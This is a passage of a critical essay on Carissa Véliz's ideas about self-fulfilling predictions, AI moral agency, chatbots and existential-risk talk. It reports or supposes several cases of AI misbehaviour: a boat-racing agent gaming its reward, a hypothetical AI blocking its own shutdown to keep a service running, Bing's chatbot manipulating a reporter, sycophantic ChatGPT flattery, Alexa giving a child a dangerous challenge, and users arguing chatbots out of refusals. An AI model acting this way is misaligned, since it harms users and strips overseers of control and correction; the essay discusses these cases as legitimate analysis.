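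Véliz's own example in *Prophecy* is Harvard's health insurance for its employees. The university used to pay a proportion of the cost of two plans, which favoured those who chose the expensive one. When it began paying the same amount for everyone, only sicker employees chose the expensive plan, its price rose, and after a few years the plan disappeared. The employees sorted themselves without any algorithm. The same would happen to the invented pool if another insurer offered the 80 lower-risk people cover for £25, since the remaining 20 would then have to pay £400. To keep a pool together, a ban on prediction therefore has to cover every insurer, and insurance may also have to be compulsory.

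### Hiring and loans

The clearer cases of self-fulfilling prediction come from jobs and credit. Véliz defended them against Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology podcast, in the conversation transcribed in StationLM's *Are We Too Obsessed With AI Predictions?* (2026). She gives the example of an algorithm that rejects a candidate as unemployable. Employers use much the same algorithm, trained on much the same data, so they all reject the candidate. The supplier can then claim to be 99.9% accurate. Véliz compares this to "a murder weapon that disappears upon striking", because no one collects data on how the candidate would have done.

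The example combines two predictions. If the algorithm predicts that the candidate won't find work, the rejections make that true. If it predicts that the candidate would do the job badly, the rejections leave that untested. This second prediction may still become true later, because long unemployment weakens skills and leaves a gap in the CV that the next algorithm can count against the candidate.

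Loans are a clearer example of the mechanism. Suppose two people each borrow £10,000 over five years (these figures are also invented). The lender's model rates one as safe, and she pays 6% interest, or about £193 a month. It rates the other as risky, and he pays 20%, or about £265 a month. If each can spare £220 a month, only he will default, and the lender will record both predictions as correct.

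Kantrowitz objected that a bank's job is to lend money and get it back, and that if a model helps, the bank should check it for bias and keep using it. Véliz saw value in checking, but said the bank "will never have the counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if it had lent to the people it turned away. A bank can't know this for any one applicant, but it could estimate how many of them would have repaid by approving a small random sample of those its model rejects and counting how many repay.

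Véliz would rather have banks use fixed criteria, such as having $10,000 in an account. Applicants can prove they have the money or see how much more they need to save. These are real advantages over a score that nobody can explain. But by her own account, banks use the criterion because people who save are likely to repay, so it is also a prediction, though a simpler one that applicants can see. A person rejected for having only $9,000 may be harmed just as much as one rejected because of a score.

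Kantrowitz suggested that rejected job candidates should write directly to the manager. Véliz knows a computer scientist whose normal applications fail but who gets excellent offers from senior people who know his work. But she replied that companies increasingly close that route, and that it rewards pushy people over quiet ones with other talents. Her argument is stronger, because getting round the algorithm helps only the few people who manage it.

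The University of Oxford's summary of *Prophecy* includes the claim that predictions about humans "tend to be" self-fulfilling, but the examples support only the weaker claim that they can be.

### Who gains the power

Banks and employers had power over applicants long before they had algorithms, because they control money and jobs that people need. Véliz often cites Hannah Arendt, the philosopher of totalitarianism, who observed that there is no point in debating with a murderer who predicts the victim's death, and that one should rescue the victim instead. The murderer's prediction is accurate because he already has power over the victim.

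A prediction can add to someone's power if people trust the forecaster and are able to act. Véliz's best example is a financial agency that says a country will be in trouble. Investors believe it and withdraw their money, which causes the trouble the agency predicted. Ancient Rome made it illegal to predict the emperor's death for a similar reason. Rivals who heard the prediction would start competing for power, and the emperor often died as a result. Véliz treats the Roman law as a precedent for regulating predictions today.

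Predictions sometimes benefit someone other than the forecaster. According to Véliz, British legal insurers pay for a case only if they think it has at least a 51% chance of success. A company that mistreats people therefore only has to make a lawsuit slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, and few of its victims will sue.

People can also defeat this kind of power. When the pandemic stopped British pupils from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades, but student protests forced it to back down. Véliz thinks the protests succeeded because the case was so public and affected so many people at once. When an algorithm denies people a loan or a job, most of them either don't know an algorithm made the decision or are too isolated to organise.

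### Executives' forecasts and the jobs test

Véliz applies the idea of a veiled command to the technology industry. She told Green that when an executive says everyone will soon use AI for everything, the executive is telling people to buy, not working out whether this is true. In *The best books on Prophecy*, she told Warburton that someone who says there will be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling people not to study computer science. Thinking On Paper's *Prophecy, AI Predictions, And Tech CEO Hype* (2026), the description of another podcast interview, mentions Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and gives Véliz's view that such men are selling products when they talk about jobs.

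Amodei and Huang both profit when companies buy AI, but that doesn't explain what they forecast, because they told the public quite different things. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The following month, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

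Students seem to have behaved much as Véliz would expect. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, an October 2026 article in Business Standard, reports that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in a year. Students may have been responding to forecasts of AI job losses, or they may have noticed that recent graduates could not find work. Their choices make the forecast less likely to come true for those who do graduate, because fewer of them will compete for the remaining jobs, though employers can make it true by not hiring. Véliz accepts that forecasts can defeat or fulfil themselves, according to unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 657* (2026).

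US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below Amodei's range, though most of his five years are still to come. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). The researchers attribute the gap to people whom companies never hired, and name AI only as a possible cause. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026).

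None of these figures show whether firms are employing fewer people because of what AI can do or because they believe a forecast. A firm may leave a post empty because software already does the work, or because its directors have heard that software soon will. It may also have lost customers and mention AI because that sounds better to investors. All three cases look the same in the statistics. Following the firms afterwards would give better evidence. Output should hold up with fewer people where AI does the work, but where directors acted on a forecast too early, work should pile up and hiring should resume.

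An executive's interest in a forecast is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that AI able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems could arrive as early as 2026. That part of the forecast, at least, came true. The best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In November a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has certified the result, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026). Forecasts like Amodei's attract investment,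 which helps them come true, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on what people believe.

Véliz has also misjudged AI. In April 2026 she told Privacy Guides that large language models "can't do math" and have to switch to a calculator. But in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems require proofs. She also told Green that AI much smarter than human beings is "very far away", a forecast she made shortly before saying that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going.

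### Reviews, and the objection about populations

Jennifer Szalai's review of *Prophecy* in the New York Times, "Fortune Hunters", is dated 14 June 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI appears to list the same review as "Your Chatbot is a fortune teller, not a truth teller", a headline that repeats one of the book's claims. Véliz told McBrien and colleagues in July that the newspaper reviews had been excellent and that big technology companies had said almost nothing about the book.

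A cooler assessment from Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, calls the book worthwhile but less tight than *Privacy Is Power*, and says it could have been substantially shorter. The commentator finds most of the book's criticisms of AI familiar, though well argued and supported with creative examples. Kirkus Reviews praises the book's wide range of material as a "brisk, lively tour". The range probably helps general readers, but it also makes it easy to miss that an example about insurance and one about hiring support different conclusions.

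Véliz accepts predictions about populations, for instance in public health, but thinks nobody should decide on jobs, grants or criminal sentences by predicting what an individual will do. In Privacy Guides Community's *Beware the Power of Prediction* (2026), a forum post about her TED talk, an ordinary reader makes the most useful objection, that population predictions can discriminate too. Suppose that breast cancer mainly affects older women and that doctors encourage mammograms only after 45. A 21-year-old woman finds a lump, and her insurer refuses to pay for a scan because she is too young. The reader wants laws to prevent this use of new knowledge.

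The example is even more awkward for Véliz than the reader suggests. The woman's problem is that the insurer looked only at her age group, and a prediction that took account of the lump would have helped her. Véliz could answer that she objects to predicting what people will do, not to diagnosing illness. That would defend most of her examples about jobs and courts, but not the distinction between populations and individuals, because an algorithm's estimate for one person always comes from data about other people. In the insurance example, the 40% risk is a statistic about a group of 20, and it becomes a prediction about one of them when the insurer bills that person £400.

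## Why Véliz blames people and companies, not algorithms

Véliz does not blame the algorithm when it refuses someone a loan. She told El País in an interview that AI is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible for harming people or denying them an important opportunity. She concluded that nobody should let AI make decisions that can significantly affect a person's life, or do jobs in which people value a fellow citizen's empathy.

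Véliz argues that a moral agent acts for moral reasons, so some things must matter to it, and things can matter only to a being that feels. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot act for moral reasons and it makes no sense to hold them responsible. She concludes that people remain responsible and should make the decisions that call for responsibility.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), an academic paper, makes these steps more exact. "Feeling" means sentience, the capacity to experience at least pleasure and pain. Véliz holds that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be enough, since an agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Suppose one is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave,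 because it has never felt pain. Real algorithms resemble moral zombies only in some tasks. They can select job candidates, for example, but can't "develop a passion for French comedies".

Her best example is the marketing of expensive, low-quality American colleges. Algorithms find likely customers by searching the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The people who commissioned the software, unlike the software itself, can wonder whether this is wrong and can resign.

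### Agency without feeling

Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, has since published the most thorough reply to her, *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why the act was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. It doesn't know what being hurt feels like, but Semler sees no reason why that alone should excuse it. The zombie knows that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad, which is enough for it to work out what it ought to do.

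Véliz argued that a moral agent needs some experience of pain, but not of every kind. For example, a person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler answers that people's own experience is often a poor guide. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and people can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what an octopus feels. The octopus example is less convincing than the depression example, because people who judge that the animal is in pain already know from experience what pain is.

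The two philosophers disagree mainly about desire. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without passions. Semler defines a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and by that definition a machine could want other people to be well off. Semler admits that the argument is speculative in that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and denies that simple chatbots are moral agents. The argument therefore changes little about whom to blame today, but it undermines Véliz's claim that no machine without feelings could ever be a moral agent.

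Some of Véliz's examples are out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a chess program with moral objections could at least shut itself off in protest. Chatbots now refuse some requests and give ethical reasons, and users sometimes argue them out of refusing. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Véliz can reply that this behaviour comes from training and does not reflect moral agency. But if no behaviour would count as evidence of moral agency, her examples of what algorithms cannot do don't support her argument either, and it depends entirely on whether algorithms feel.

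In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) objects that nobody can check from outside whether something is sentient. Véliz had already answered that nobody can prove rocks are not sentient either, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says that algorithms are. Barrow replies that rocks, unlike algorithms, do not affect the world without human involvement. That difference would make a mistake about algorithms matter more, but it doesn't make them more likely to be sentient.

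The last step in the argument, from who is responsible to who should decide, is the weakest. Véliz also says that people are "fully responsible for the tools they create and use". If so, a bank that automates its lending is as responsible for each refusal as one that employs loan officers, and accountability alone is not a reason to forbid the automation. A better reason is that a loan officer can listen to an explanation and make an exception. Even that depends on working conditions, because an employee who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation can use very little judgement.

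"Fully responsible" is also too strong for cases that nobody could have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that philosophical accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. The law can avoid part of the problem by making a company pay whether or not anyone was at fault. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, do this for defective software that injures people or damages property, but they do not cover a refused loan.

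Véliz's main practical worry is that companies will use their software as a scapegoat. She thinks people feel no moral outrage at algorithms. However, *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* ("Can machines be responsible?"), a 2023 Letras Libres essay that reports her argument, cites research showing that people tend to attribute some responsibility to autonomous robots. This tendency makes Véliz's worry more reasonable because it makes software a more useful scapegoat.

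### Chatbots that guess and chatbots that flatter

Véliz applied the argument to chatbots in two short articles in 2023. *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, a column in the journal Nature, starts with a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him that he didn't love his wife. Véliz calls such systems "doubly deceptive", because a chatbot that sends a crying-with-laughter emoji isn't laughing and can't find anything funny. People can guess at a human manipulator's motives and demand redress, but they can't do either with a chatbot. She therefore argues that chatbots should be noticeably different from humans and that a specialised government agency should regulate AI.

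The column gives only indirect evidence that a chatbot's emojis change what its users do. It cites people's instinctive response to anything that looks like a face, and an experiment in which people paid more into an honesty box for tea and coffee when a photograph of eyes hung nearby. Véliz's example of physical danger doesn't involve emotion. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old who had asked for a challenge to touch a penny to a live electrical outlet.

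Flattery in ordinary words has proved at least as serious a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily. California has since adopted something close to Véliz's wider proposal. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

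In her TIME essay on Socrates, Véliz compares language models to a nightmare student who tries to "wing it" instead of admitting ignorance. She adds that even correct answers can be bullshit if whoever gives them is not aiming at the truth.

The comparison fits some models much better than others, because current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Guessing therefore can't be blamed on language models in general, and a company whose model guesses freely has tolerated a fault that some competitors have reduced. These differences weaken what Véliz wrote about the technology but strengthen her case against the companies.

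Véliz wrote in 2023 that these systems "are not based on empirical evidence or logic". That claim is harder to defend in mathematics, where AI has since produced proofs, including one of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, that pass Lean, a proof checker that rejects any argument with a gap, however plausible it sounds.

By Véliz's own account, the model cares about nothing, so it doesn't care about sounding plausible any more than it cares whether the theorem is true. "Bullshit" can then only describe what the developers designed the system to produce, and some developers now design for correctness where a computer can check it. Her criticism still applies to medical, legal and personal questions, where no program can check answers the way Lean checks proofs.

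### The September 2026 essay and talk of catastrophe

In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, published on Substack on 15 September 2026, Véliz (2026) responds to new warnings from the technology industry. She refuses to repeat them, calling them "Terminator rehashed", and finds it ridiculous that one word from an executive whose company is about to go public can change the global conversation. In a passage that Magro (2026) quotes in Spanish in *Resistir la IA* ("Resisting AI"), she writes that the question is how dangerous the people and companies that produce and use AI are, not how dangerous AI is. She repeats that only human beings, not algorithms, are moral agents.

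Taken literally, that last claim also clears companies of blame, because a company feels nothing. Semler points out that many philosophers count corporations as moral agents even though corporations have no consciousness. Véliz could say that "the company" is shorthand for its directors and staff, who do feel. But in a large firm one team collects the data, another trains the model and a customer on another continent uses it, and perhaps none of them knew enough to foresee the harm. Blaming the company itself is often the only practical option, and Véliz's theory of agency doesn't explain how a company can deserve blame.

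The essay mainly criticizes talk of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Véliz's example is a forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. She tells readers to ask who is making the forecast, who gains if people believe it, and whether the number comes from data or is made up. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast interview with her, describes both hype and predictions of doom as tools of control, in line with her idea that forecasts are disguised commands. On this view, a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power.

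It also draws attention away from harm that is already happening. The Creative Process' *The Fight for the Future* opens with a passage about forecasts already used to decide who gets emergency care and who lives or dies in war. Véliz expressed the same priority when she told Krauze that human beings worry her more than artificial intelligence.

Her questions are good, but the answers aren't always the ones she expects. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. Véliz also points out that humanity has long been able to destroy itself with nuclear weapons, but governments responded to those weapons with treaties and inspections, so the comparison supports taking a new danger seriously. And if a figure of 10% has no data behind it, the right conclusion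 is that nobody knows the risk, not that it is small.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against Véliz's claim as it applies to the public. It doesn't show how legislators and newspaper editors divide their time, and distracting them could do more damage.

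### Harm that nobody intends

In her paper, Véliz accepts much of what AI safety researchers need to make their case. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Véliz objects to his word "drives", because nothing in the machine feels a pull, but in the same passage she accepts that goal-driven behaviour can reveal how dangerous such tools may become. She also relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. She infers that the smartest robot might not care at all about the well-being of others, which is much the same reason Bostrom fears superintelligent AI.

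A system can go wrong without wanting anything. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to finish the race. Instead, it circled indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

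A company might tell a far more capable AI system to keep a service running and give it control of the servers. The system couldn't do this if it were switched off, so it might block the switch, even though nobody asked it to. It wouldn't need to fear death to do so. The company would be responsible for the damage, but saying so wouldn't tell engineers how to prevent it. Blame and compensation also come after the harm, so they would be useless against a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

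Véliz can answer that people decide whether to build and release such a system, so controlling those people controls the risk. This is a strong reply, and most safety researchers who call for regulation would agree with it. But regulators need technical evidence about how systems behave to know which ones to stop. In her Substack essay, Véliz tells readers to ask how dangerous the companies are instead of how dangerous AI is, but a regulator would have to ask both.

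In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei separates the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions from the dangers of people using AI to destroy or to seize power. He shares some of Véliz's impatience, complaining that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices used language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has the kind of interest Véliz tells readers to look for. But the argument for the first danger does not depend on him, since Omohundro made much of it long before Anthropic existed.

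The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the personalities and politics of the AI world as beside the point when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction. It calls the plan to build AI that surpasses humanity in every way "ludicrously dangerous", and suggests that executives mostly escape accountability for the plan because it sounds so ludicrous. If that is right, readers who laugh at the forecast of extinction help the people Véliz wants to hold responsible escape accountability.

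Others take positions between these. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who called data a toxic asset before Véliz did, rejects the phrase "going rogue" in an October 2026 post but still treats the behaviour as dangerous. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) share Véliz's wish to move the debate from superintelligence to accountability, but say they take long-term risks seriously too. Véliz could adopt either view without changing anything she says about moral agency.

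### Readers in Spanish and English

Carlos Magro, who writes in Spanish about education, endorsed the Substack essay the day after it appeared, saying he had been meaning to write something similar but Véliz had done it much better. He adds the linguist George Lakoff's advice never to answer a question in an opponent's terms but to reframe it. Applying this to schools, he wants teachers to challenge the story that AI is inevitable, and he insists that resisting AI as companies now design it does not mean rejecting technology. Véliz also tells readers to ask for evidence, which is hard to reconcile with Magro's view that facts are never enough because people ignore those that don't fit their frame, since someone who followed his advice strictly would never find out whether a warning about AI was true.

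The point that AI cannot care has also reached readers with no special interest in technology. Michèle Mendelssohn and Charlie Tyson repeat it in a July 2026 Guardian essay on why people with endless entertainment feel bored and empty. The University of Oxford's *Professor Michèle Mendelssohn co-authors essay on decadence for the Guardian* gives the essay's theme as "decadence without pleasure". There, the point is more about what people miss when a machine keeps them company than about who should answer for a refused loan.

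Under Magro's post, a reader named Ramón Besonías replied that understanding is not the same as acting. He agrees with essays like these but says they leave ordinary citizens behaving as before and feeling more powerless. He would like writing that moves people to act as well as think. The passages Magro quotes do leave readers with little to do beyond asking themselves what future they want and what they are doing to build it. Véliz was more practical in her Nature column three years earlier, when she called for a government agency and told companies to stop their chatbots from pretending to have feelings.
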